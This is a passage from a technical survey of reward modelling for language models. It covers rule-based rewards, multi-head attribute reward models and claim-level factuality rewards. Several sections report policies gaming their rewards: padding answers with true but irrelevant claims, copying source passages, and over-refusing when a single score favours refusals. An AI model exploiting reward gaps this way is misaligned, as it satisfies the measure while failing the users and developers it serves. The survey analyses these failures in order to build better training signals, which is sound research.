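The rule-based model's lead over the helpfulness-only model looks small, at 1.3 points with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The mix of prompts probably favors the helpfulness-only model, since only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a hard refusal. Mu and colleagues also tested the models on 790 unsafe requests from real conversations. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier and one of the judges, rated 85.7% of the helpfulness-only model's responses as safe, against 95.2% for the rule-based model and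 98.8% for the human-feedback model.

The human-feedback baseline might have done better with better data. An earlier version refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its safety data came with a bad refusal, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers added more bad refusals by hand, and the 91.7 figure is for the corrected version. Rule Based Rewards avoid this problem because the grader lowers the score whenever the policy refuses unnecessarily.

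### Choosing which rules to apply

Checking a response against 100 rules takes a lot of work, and most of the rules will be irrelevant to it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, pick five of the 100 rules for each comparison of two responses. They favour the rules with the largest gaps between the two responses' scores, such as 0.9 and 0.2, because a rule on which both score 0.9 can't help to choose between them. They also give some extra weight to rules whose wording is close to the prompt's topic.

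Finding the largest gaps would require scoring both responses on all 100 rules, which the researchers wanted to avoid. They did this once, for 63,000 pairs of responses, and trained a small language model to predict the five best rules from the text alone. For new pairs, a larger model scores both responses on those five rules, and the response with the higher average is preferred.

Li and colleagues prove that choosing the rules with the largest gaps between the two responses' scores makes the rules' verdicts as informative as possible about the true preference. This holds only if a larger gap means the rule is more likely to favor the better response. A grader that is confidently wrong about a rule will also produce a large gap, and the method will then select that rule.

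The researchers used 1,000 pairs labelled this way to train an ordinary reward model with one score. This separates the rules much less than Sparrow does. Using separate rules improved the training labels, but the score doesn't show which rule a response broke, and a developer who wants to change a rule's importance has to relabel the data and retrain.

On the safety part of RewardBench, the reward model scored 95.1%, up from 92.7% before this training. Using all 100 rules gave 93.9%, and using five random rules gave 93.3%. The gain came mostly from one set of 136 questions that a model should refuse, where the reward model got 19 more right. On XSTest's safe prompts, its accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.2%, which is 8 more mistakes. Every other way of choosing rules did better on those prompts. The pool contained only safety rules, which may have pushed the reward model towards refusal.

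### How well models detect broken rules

All of these methods need a model that can detect when a response breaks a rule. In *COMPLIBENCH*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on 318 simulated customer service conversations for airlines, healthcare and insurance. They took guidelines from real companies and expanded them with a language model. They then secretly altered some of the instructions that a simulated agent followed, so they knew where the agent would depart from the original guidelines. To make the benchmark hard, they searched for alterations that a language model judge missed.

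The researchers tested nine existing reward models, which only had to classify whether each of the agent's turns broke the guidelines. No model got every turn right in more than 37.8% of the conversations in any of the three domains. The model that reached 37.8%, for airlines, managed only 11.9% for healthcare and 14.8% for insurance. Most of the reward models were heavily biased toward one answer. One caught 96% of the healthcare violations but also flagged 86% of the compliant turns.

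Two features of the test make these results look worse. The conversations average 16.6 turns, and a judge that got 95% of turns right, with independent mistakes, would get only about 43% of such conversations completely right. Also, four of the reward models return only a score, and Yang and colleagues counted a negative score as a violation. Scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so a threshold tuned for each model might have helped, but probably not enough to make these models accurate, because the five models that gave their verdicts in words did no better.

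General language models did better on a harder version of the task, in which they also had to name the guideline that applied to each turn. Gemini 3 Pro got 57.1% of the healthcare conversations completely right and about half of the others. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,400 airline examples. Its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 51.5% on new airline conversations and from under 2% to 45.7% on healthcare conversations, which were not in the training data. The poor results from off-the-shelf reward models therefore reflect their training more than any limit on models of this size.

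In 57% of its errors on compliant turns and 70% of its missed violations, GPT-5 matched the turn to the wrong guideline or the wrong step of a procedure. A judge given a long rulebook must first work out which rule applies. Sparrow's rule reward model avoided much of this problem because each question named a single rule.

### Missing, conflicting and vague rules

Even if a judge never makes a mistake about a rule, the set of rules can still be inadequate. Glaese and colleagues left out doxing, which is publishing someone's private details, because they weren't sure how to express it as a rule. A polite response that reveals a stranger's home address could pass all of Sparrow's specific rules. A general rule against harm can fill some of these gaps. When raters targeted Sparrow's general rule, between 3% and 4% of the conversations revealed harms that no specific rule covered. But raters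 agreed less about this rule, so the signal is weaker for harms that only the general rule covers.

An omission from the content policy can do more damage with Rule Based Rewards. If the policy leaves out a kind of harmful request, the system may treat such requests as harmless and apply the rules for compliance, which reward a full answer and penalise a refusal. Mu and colleagues used a simplified policy that covered only erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and they note that a real product would need many more categories.

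Some harms show up only across many conversations, so adding another rule about individual replies wouldn't address them. Sparrow could follow its rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Reinforcement learning raised the model's bias score on Winogender, a test of gender stereotypes, from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 is balanced and 1 means the model always favours the stereotype.

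Even Sparrow's short list of rules contains conflicts. One rule requires it to address the user's question clearly, and another forbids medical advice and tells it to suggest a doctor. If someone asks how much of a painkiller to take for a headache, naming a dose breaks the second rule and only referring them to a doctor arguably breaks the first. A perfect rule reward model would detect a violation either way. Separate scores make the conflict visible. Glaese and colleagues point out that developers can also change the weights between rules later without collecting new judgements, but developers can't determine the right weights from the scores.

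Rule Based Rewards settle many conflicts earlier, by assigning one type of response to each prompt, so they depend on the prompts being labelled correctly. Human labels agreed with OpenAI's automatic system on 85% of the prompts it labelled as ones to answer and 90% of those it labelled for hard refusal. On a mislabelled prompt, the grader can judge every proposition correctly and still reward the wrong type of response. CompliBench offers little evidence on conflicts, because Yang and colleagues designed its guidelines not to contradict one another.

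Vague rules cause trouble for people as well as models. Sparrow's rule on microaggressions concerns statements that communicate bias "in subtle ways", and raters' agreement on it was low. Even the researchers needed several attempts to judge a conversation in which a user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend. One thought Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman, but a colleague pointed out that it hadn't. Another then noticed that Sparrow had called itself "clearly not a male", which might suggest that it had some other gender and so break a different rule.

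Mu and colleagues reduce vagueness by choosing propositions that are easy to check, such as whether a response contains an apology. They acknowledge that this is harder for subjective qualities, such as what makes an essay good. Relying on easily checked propositions can also narrow the target, since a response can contain the right apology and still be cold or unhelpful.

One of CompliBench's examples shows how a vague guideline can affect the answer key. Under the guideline, when a caller reports a damaged wheelchair and wants compensation, the agent should transfer them to a human or a "claims workflow". The simulated agent began taking the claim itself. GPT-5 accepted this as a claims workflow, but the benchmark counts its verdict as an error because the agent didn't transfer the caller. A company's own staff could easily disagree about that case, and a better judge model would not settle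 the disagreement.

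## Several attribute scores from one reward model

Sparrow's rule reward model could score 23 targets, but it needed a separate question for each one. A developer who always wants the same few scores can give one reward model several outputs and get all the scores at once. Each output, called an attribute head, scores one named quality, such as correctness or verbosity.

A reward model of this kind has two parts. The backbone, a language model without its usual last layer, turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Each head then multiplies those numbers by its own weights and adds up the results. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, writes this last step as

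score = w · h(x, y) + b.

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state for prompt x and response y, w is the head's list of weights, and b is a constant. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so 19 heads need about 78,000 weights. Nineteen separate reward models of that size would have 152 billion parameters in total.

Heads add little compute because they share nearly all of the model, but this sharing also makes their mistakes less independent. Meta's two reward models started from the same kind of checkpoint, but training could then change every layer of each one separately. Heads differ only in the last step. If the backbone gives a right and a wrong answer the same hidden state, each head will give both answers the same score.

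### Learning from ratings

A preference dataset records which response an annotator chose, but not why, so a reward model trained on it can learn to reward length instead of quality. To address this, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) released an NVIDIA dataset of 37,000 samples rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Its successor, HelpSteer2 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), has fewer responses but better ratings. The final dataset contains 21,362 responses, two for each prompt, and at least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 on all five attributes. Agreement between annotators (weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was at first 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. NVIDIA and its contractor raised it to 0.79 and 0.43 by clarifying the guidelines, removing unreliable annotators and discarding about half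 of all annotations. Part of the rise is automatic, because they kept the three ratings of each response that agreed most.

The heads learn from these ratings by regression. Training minimises the squared difference between each predicted score and the human rating. If people rated a response 4 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity, and the heads predict 3 and 2.5, the errors add 1 and 0.25 to the loss.

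Unlike Bradley-Terry training, regression gives the scores a fixed scale, so a response scored 4 on one prompt is meant to be better than a response scored 2 on another. Wang and colleagues also argue that predicting verbosity separately helps the model distinguish length from quality.

This table gives the correlation of each human rating with helpfulness, to show how distinct the five targets are. A correlation of 1 means that the two ratings rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

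| Rating | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so correctness alone accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues think that factual accuracy became more important once nearly all the responses were coherent. Alternatively, annotators who liked a response overall may also have tended to mark it as correct. Either way, the correctness and helpfulness heads of a reward model trained on these ratings learn nearly the same thing.

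Verbosity has a much lower correlation with helpfulness, which suggests that annotators didn't rate responses as more helpful just because they were long. Coherence is a weak target because its average rating was 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little variation for a head to learn from.

To train a policy, NVIDIA combined three of the scores into one:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

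Complexity and verbosity got no weight, and the two nearly identical attributes together got 1.45 of the total 1.9. Wang and colleagues chose these weights because they best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench prompts, so the combined score's results on that benchmark would be slightly inflated.

A Llama 3 70B reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench. The same base model trained on the older HelpSteer dataset scored 66.1%, even though both datasets have the same five attributes. Having several heads is therefore not enough for a high score, and the quality of the ratings and responses can matter much more. The HelpSteer2 model also scored 92.8% on safety comparisons without a safety head. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that people implicitly associate helpful responses with safe ones.

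After reinforcement learning with the combined score, the policy did better on some tests of helpfulness, but its score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.60 to 0.56, even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward. TruthfulQA uses multiple-choice questions to test whether models pick true answers over common falsehoods. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy got worse at multiple-choice questions because the training prompts included few of them.

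Separate scores also let developers aim for a middle value of an attribute. NVIDIA used a method called SteerLM to train policies to write responses with requested attribute values. Requesting 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 2 for complexity and verbosity worked better than requesting 4 for all five. Such a target is harder to express with a single score that the policy tries to raise.

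### Changing the weights with the prompt

NVIDIA's combined score used the same weights for every prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed weights are too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer, but it hardly matters for a maths problem. The paper's reward model, ArmoRM, has 19 heads and a gating network, a small neural network that sets the heads' weights for each prompt.

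The researchers took the backbone from an existing Llama 3 8B reward model and froze it. They fitted the 19 heads to ratings from eight datasets, which took so little computation that it could run on a CPU. Finally, they used the Bradley-Terry loss to train the gating network on ten sets of comparisons, leaving the backbone and heads unchanged.

Most of the heads turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity. The gating network's weights are never negative, so no combination of them could cancel this shared preference for long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract some of the verbosity score from each of the others:

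r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r(verbosity).

They choose each λᵢ so that the corrected score r′ᵢ has zero rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The total reward is then

R(x, y) = g₁(x) · r′₁ + … + g₁₉(x) · r′₁₉,

where the weights g(x) come from the gating network and add up to 1.

Suppose a reward model has just three heads, for helpfulness, safety and verbosity, and uses the verbosity score only for the correction. Let λ be 0.5 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. With invented scores for three responses, the totals are:

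| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity | Corrected helpfulness | Total, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Total, weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answer | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Padded answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

If the gating network treats the prompt as ordinary, it might give helpfulness a weight of 0.9, and the concise answer wins. Without the correction, the padded answer would have won by 0.76 to 0.67. If the network treats the prompt as risky and gives safety a weight of 0.8, the refusal wins. The heads' scores are the same in both cases, so the change in weights is what changes the winner.

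ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its backbone. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on the hard chat comparisons and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning. Since the backbone was unchanged, its hidden state must already have contained information that the original single score didn't reflect. The comparison doesn't show whether the heads, the gating network, the verbosity correction or the extra training data helped most.

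The design has two weaknesses. The gating network receives only the prompt, so it can give safety a low weight when an innocent question gets a dangerous response. The verbosity correction works only on average and only for responses like those in the reference dataset. It will also penalise long answers to questions that need them.

### What a head measures

A head is named after the ratings used to train it, but it may not measure the named quality. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies the style and substance of responses separately. In the chat domain, the worse response contains a planted factual error. In maths and code, the worse response gets the problem wrong, and in safety it either helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Every response has a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting.

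These pairs can be difficult for a reward model. One model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

Liu and colleagues used the benchmark to test the correctness and verbosity heads of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, NVIDIA's largest HelpSteer2 model. If the heads measured the attributes they are named for, better responses would get higher correctness scores at any length, and longer responses would get higher verbosity scores whether or not they were right. When they plotted the scores, the correctness head clearly separated good from bad responses only in the safety domain. In maths and code, the scores of good and bad responses overlapped heavily.

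Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty separating correctness from other factors in these domains. The backbone may also have failed to detect the errors. A model that can't detect errors in a calculation will give right and wrong answers similar correctness scores, however well its heads are separated. Nemotron's overall accuracy fits this explanation. It is 87.5% for safety, but 59.8% for maths and 59.4% for code, where guessing would give 50%.

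Even when the correctness head succeeds on safety, it is measuring something closer to whether the response is appropriate than whether it is factually correct. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb is no more factually correct than explaining it accurately, yet the head prefers the refusal. This is unsurprising, because the correctness ratings it was trained on almost duplicate the helpfulness ratings.

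Nemotron was still less sensitive to style than some reward models with one score. Its accuracy fell from 81.0% when the better response had the more elaborate style to 56.1% when the worse response did. The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a single-score model that was slightly more accurate overall, fell from 89.0% to 46.6%. Separate heads may have contributed to Nemotron's smaller drop, but Nemotron is also more than 40 times as large and was trained on different data.

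Sometimes the rating instructions cause the mismatch between label and score. In *Pragma-VL*, GPT-4o rated responses for harmlessness from −2 to 2. A harmless answer to a harmless question normally gets 0, and so does a bare refusal of a dangerous request. Only a refusal that explains the risks can get 2. A head trained on these ratings measures both how much harm a response does and how well it refuses, so a developer can't assume that a response scoring 0 is less safe than one scoring 2.

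A developer might check for overlap by comparing the heads' weights. Nadaf's library calculates the cosine between two heads' weight vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. It classifies two heads as aligned if the cosine is above 0.5, orthogonal if it is between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict if it is below −0.3.

Orthogonal weights don't guarantee unrelated scores. For example, if two heads have weight vectors w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), the cosine between them is 0. But if the hidden states for three responses are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the two heads give identical scores. In general, the covariance between two heads' scores is w₁ᵀΣw₂, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden state. Developers therefore need to compare the scores on actual responses, including the kind the policy writes after training.

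It is also hard to tell from the weights which parts of the backbone a score depends on. For about 695 pairs of responses, Nadaf measured how much each network component appeared to add to the reward. He then swapped each component's activity between the better and the worse response and measured how much the reward changed. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.03 for ArmoRM and −0.26 for Skywork's model, so a component that appears to add a lot to the reward may have little effect on it when changed.

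### Trusting some heads more than others

A developer might give less weight to less reliable heads. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called ENCORE. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely a head's ratings are spread. Entropy is 0 if every response gets the same rating, and highest if all ratings are equally common.

The researchers chose ten safety rules from the pool of 100 that Li, Gao and colleagues used, and asked a Llama 3 70B model to rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on each rule. They then checked how often the higher-rated response was the one annotators preferred. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined.

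ENCORE turns this pattern into weights. If H is the entropy of a rule's ratings, the rule's weight is

e^(−H/τ) / (sum of e^(−H/τ) over all the rules),

with τ normally set to 2. For two rules with entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, the weights would be 0.62 and 0.38. A smaller τ would favour the first rule more strongly. The method needs no training beyond that of the heads, and unlike ArmoRM's gating network, its weights are the same for every prompt, so a developer can read them directly. Li and colleagues report that it beat equal and random weights on RewardBench's safety tasks.

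The explanation for the pattern is less convincing than the correlations. Li and colleagues suggest that widely spread ratings resemble random guessing, and argue mathematically that training would leave the weight of such a rule near zero. But a head could use all five ratings equally often and still always rate the better response higher. A head that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and would get the largest weight, although it can't distinguish between any responses. The negative correlation may hold for Llama models' ratings on these ten rules but not for other raters or attributes.

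An important rule can also have unreliable ratings. A rule against a serious but subtle harm, for example, may get noisy ratings because the harm is hard to judge. ENCORE would reduce that rule's influence, but a developer might prefer to collect better ratings for it.

### One head or several in training

The evidence so far mostly concerns accuracy on fixed sets of responses. *Pragma-VL* compares three reward models trained on the same data, as well as the policies trained with them. The single-head model gives only an overall score. The sequential model has heads for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a small network learns to combine their scores. The parallel model has heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and the overall score, all trained together.

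The first results column below gives each reward model's accuracy on the overall preference, for pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least 2. The other results columns describe the policy before and after training. SIUO is a set of prompts in which a safe image and a safe text are risky when combined. Its "effective" rate penalises overly simple refusals.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Helpfulness win rate against the original policy | Successful attacks | Safe on SIUO | Effective on SIUO |
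|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 50.0% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 92.2% |
| Single head | 79.1% | 13.9% | 37.3% | 41.9% | 46.7% |
| Sequential heads | 85.5% | 51.4% | 48.5% | 39.2% | 95.8% |
| Parallel heads | 96.3% | 62.7% | 31.7% | 63.5% | 95.2% |

With the single-head reward model, the policy became much less helpful, but it also withstood more attacks and was slightly safer on SIUO than before training. The researchers describe this result as a failure to learn a meaningful reward, but the table suggests a narrower failure. The single score seems to have rewarded refusals too generously, and the policy exploited this.

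The sequential model's weakness appears to be how it combines its scores. Its helpfulness head was 92.6% accurate and its harmlessness head 87.9%, yet its overall accuracy was only 85.5%. The combining network receives only the two scores, not the prompt, so it can't directly distinguish an answer about cooking from an answer about weapons when both score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness. The parallel model's overall head uses the full hidden state, which contains information about the prompt. Much of the parallel model's advantage may come from this information rather than from the separate heads.

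This access makes the reward less transparent. The policy trains on the overall head's score, which is a separate output and not a fixed sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. A developer can look at those two scores, but they don't fully explain the reward. The overall head could give a high score to a response that scores poorly on both.

*Pragma-VL* also gives a proof that parallel heads should have lower error than a single head. The argument is that ratings for several attributes give the shared backbone more information to learn from than an overall rating alone. This is a reason to train with more detailed labels, even if the developer uses only one score afterwards. The proof assumes that network changes that raise an attribute's score also tend to raise the overall score. That assumption is least likely to hold when helpfulness and safety conflict, and Tanwar and Atanasova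 found that the two can compete for the same neurons.

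## Separate rewards for factual errors, irrelevance and missing information

A correctness head that gives a long answer a single score doesn't show which sentence was wrong. If nine sentences are true and one is false, the policy gets the same feedback on all ten. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and gave each reward at the point in the text where the error occurs.

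### Three kinds of error

The researchers used questions that need a paragraph of explanation and supplied Wikipedia passages containing the relevant facts. They first fine-tuned their policy, a small language model called T5-large, on 1,000 human-written answers. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in its answers to other questions.

| Error | Unit of text | Agreement between two workers |
|---|---|---|
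| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

The researchers chose these units after comparing two workers' marks on 300 answers. The workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a given sentence contained an error. Their agreement on missing information is less impressive than it looks, because workers called 75% of answers incomplete and two people guessing at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time.

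All three reward models started from Longformer, a language model for long inputs. The relevance model takes the question and the answer, and returns +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence. The factual model also takes the passages, and returns +1 or −1 for each sentence. The completeness model returns one number for the whole answer, and was trained on pairwise comparisons using the Bradley-Terry loss.

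The relevance model classified 69.6% of sentence parts correctly, the factual model 77.8% of sentences, and the completeness model got 70.9% of its comparisons right. A model trained on the same workers' overall preferences got only 57.2% of its comparisons right. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge specific errors more consistently than overall quality. The completeness comparisons may also have been easier to predict because a program built them by matching words in the answers to words in the passages.

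### Where the reward falls

During training, each token (a word or part of a word) gets the reward

w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃ − β · log( π(token) / π₀(token) ).

R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the relevance, factuality and completeness scores. Each is zero unless the token ends a unit that its reward model scores. Their weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The last term is the usual KL penalty, applied to each token.

Suppose someone asks who flew on Apollo 11 and when it landed on the Moon. The policy gets the year wrong and leaves out the third astronaut, Michael Collins. If the reward models judge every sentence correctly and the completeness score is −1, the weighted rewards without the KL penalty are:

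| Sentence | Relevance | Factual | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Armstrong commanded Apollo 11. | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| Buzz Aldrin piloted its lunar module. | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| It landed in July 1968. | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The answer earns 1.1 in total. The penalty for the wrong year comes right after the sentence that contains it. A single preference reward would come at the last word, and the training algorithm would need many other answers to identify which sentence had lowered it.

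The weights can still make a false statement score higher than an omission. The false sentence lowers the reward by only 0.2 before completeness is counted, because it is relevant. If deleting it lowered the completeness score from −1 to −2, the answer would earn 1.0, which is less than it earns with the wrong year. This could happen because a sentence with the wrong year shares most of its words with the passage that gives the right one.

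Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment with only one target to isolate the effect of where in the text the reward is given. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier called Perspective. One version got a single reward at the end of the text. The other got a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score before the sentence minus the score after it. These rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant. The highest toxicity among four samples averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also gave more fluent text. However, the researchers tuned the two versions separately and ended up with a weaker KL penalty for the sentence rewards, which may explain part of the difference.

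### Comparison with a single preference reward

On the long-form questions, training on either the preference reward or the three separate rewards reduced factual errors. The factual reward model classified 74.9% of sentences as free of factual errors before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after training on the preference reward, and 81.6% after training on the separate rewards. The share of sentence parts that passed the relevance model's check fell from 51.3% to 48.2% with the preference reward and stayed at 51.3% with the separate rewards. The policy trained on the separate rewards had trained against these same reward models, so their scores alone would be weak evidence, but human annotators also found fewer factual and relevance errors in its answers.

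The annotators compared 200 pairs of answers for completeness. They favoured the policy with separate rewards in 19.5% of pairs and the preference-trained policy in 9.5%, and called the rest ties. For overall quality, the figures were 30.5% and 24.5%, or 61 wins against 49, a lead small enough to be chance. Still, the separate rewards at least matched the preference reward on overall quality, the judgement the preference reward was trained to predict. Collecting either kind of label took workers about six minutes per question.

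### Relevance against completeness

Wu and colleagues then changed the relevance weight while keeping the other two fixed. In another experiment, they removed one reward at a time. The first three rows below show results on the test set, and the others show results on a development set. All the scores come from the reward models.

| Training reward | Average length | Relevant parts | Factual sentences | Completeness |
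|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance weight 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| Relevance weight 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| Relevance weight 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |
| All three rewards | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 |
| No relevance reward | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 |
| No factual reward | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 |
| No completeness reward | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 |

The policy copied long stretches of the passages when it was trained without the relevance reward. Without the factual reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made up a lot of facts.

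The conflict arises because the same background information can lower the relevance score and raise the completeness score. If the relevance model accepts an extra clause with probability q, the clause changes the reward by 0.3 × (2q − 1) on average, which is a loss when q is below one half. The same clause can raise the completeness score if it covers something the answer lacked. The relevance model is also least reliable on background information, which was the subject of all 20 disagreements with human labels in one sample.

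The factual reward also encourages longer answers, since each sentence that passes earns another 0.5. The factual model made many of its mistakes on sentences that rephrased the passages, so copying the passages was a safer way to earn this reward. A verbosity head would measure the extra length, but a developer would still have to decide how much background information a reader wants.

### Checking claims instead of sentences

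Later methods split answers into claims, each stating a single piece of information. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, extract the claims with a language model and check each one against web search results. If an answer contains T claims and the search results support F of them, its reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B.

The first term measures precision and the second detail. B is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with different combinations of these terms. The results are averages over six benchmarks:

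| Reward | Supported claims, share | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The second and third rows show excellent results in every column but the last, because the policy had learned to add true statements that hardly addressed the question. In an early experiment, a model's answer about the lawyer Leon Wildes gave his field, immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about that field. The judge's term mostly fixed this, but the problem came back when the researchers gave detail more weight.

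Claim rewards also differ in how confident a policy should be before it adds a claim. The precision term above rises, on average, only if the new claim's chance of being supported exceeds F / (T + 1), which is roughly the answer's precision so far. Adding a claim that is 80% likely to be true can therefore lower the expected reward of a very accurate answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead gives each correct claim 1 − ε and each wrong one −ε, so adding a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being correct is above ε. An answer that fails a minimum standard for relevance or format gets −1 regardless of its claims.

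*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) returns to a single reward for the whole answer, which is 1 only if evidence supports everything in it. The paper argues that this is simpler and less noisy than a continuous score. Adding a claim can never raise the chance of earning that 1, so the method relies on the KL penalty to keep the original model's correct answers likely. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps truthfulness and coverage separate, and measures coverage with a checklist of facts. True but irrelevant claims don't count toward coverage, but the checklist contains only facts the base model could already express.

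Chen and colleagues check claims one by one but add the results into a single reward for the answer, so the reward again doesn't show where an error is. *BALTO* (2026) locates errors more precisely than Wu and colleagues' method does. If an answer wrongly states that revenue fell by 11.4%, it penalises only the tokens for "11.4%".

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including that of Chen and colleagues, but none reproduced in full. When they trained the same Llama model with each method, only two improvements in long answers were statistically significant. One was an artefact of a model writing single-sentence answers, and the other was a gain of 0.017, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Chen and colleagues' method. The replication of that method used a tenth of the original training steps and updated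 only a small set of added weights, so it doesn't refute the published gains.

Amatya and colleagues confirmed the weakness with irrelevant claims. About 36% of the biographies from the replicated model contained true claims that didn't address the prompt, and answers with more of these claims tended to earn a higher reward. The other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher shares, up to about 46%. The reward fails to discourage this filler, but these figures don't show that the reward caused it.

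### Claim rewards for a customer support agent

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) used claim rewards to train an agent that answers customers' questions about a referral programme. Past replies by human operators were available as training data, but the operators could look up records that the agent couldn't. The agent's own sources fully supported only 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims in these replies. An agent that imitated the operators would therefore learn to state things it couldn't check.

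The researchers therefore scored precision against the evidence the agent had retrieved in the conversation, and coverage against only the operator claims that its sources supported. They tested different rewards on 500 past conversations. Below, "flagged answers" means the study's hallucination rate, which is the share of text answers in which a GPT-5.5 judge found an unsupported claim, a distorted claim or a violation of a response rule. "Intent match" is the share of all outcomes, including transfers to an operator, that addressed the customer's need.

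| Training | Flagged answers | Intent match | Answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| F1 of precision and coverage | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| F1 with retrieval bonus | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| The same with compliance gate | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |
| Imitation of filtered GPT-5.5 conversations | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |

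Precision and coverage conflict here, much as relevance and completeness did in Wu and colleagues' work. Rewarding coverage alone produced an agent that addressed customers' needs but made unsupported claims, while rewarding precision alone encouraged short or evasive replies.

Neither score can detect a true statement that the agent should not disclose. For example, the agent's tools may show the bonus that an inviter will receive, but its rules forbid telling the invited friend. The researchers added a compliance gate, which multiplies the reward by 0.4 + 0.6g, where g runs from 0 for the worst compliance to 1 for the best. An answer keeps at least 40% of its reward, so one that would have earned 0.9 still gets 0.36 with the worst compliance score, more than a fully compliant answer that earns 0.3.

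The gate lowered the share of flagged answers from 26.7% to 17.2%. Some of that drop was predictable because the judge had counted broken rules all along. Intent match fell from 60.2% to 59.1%, a change too small to mean much with only 500 conversations.

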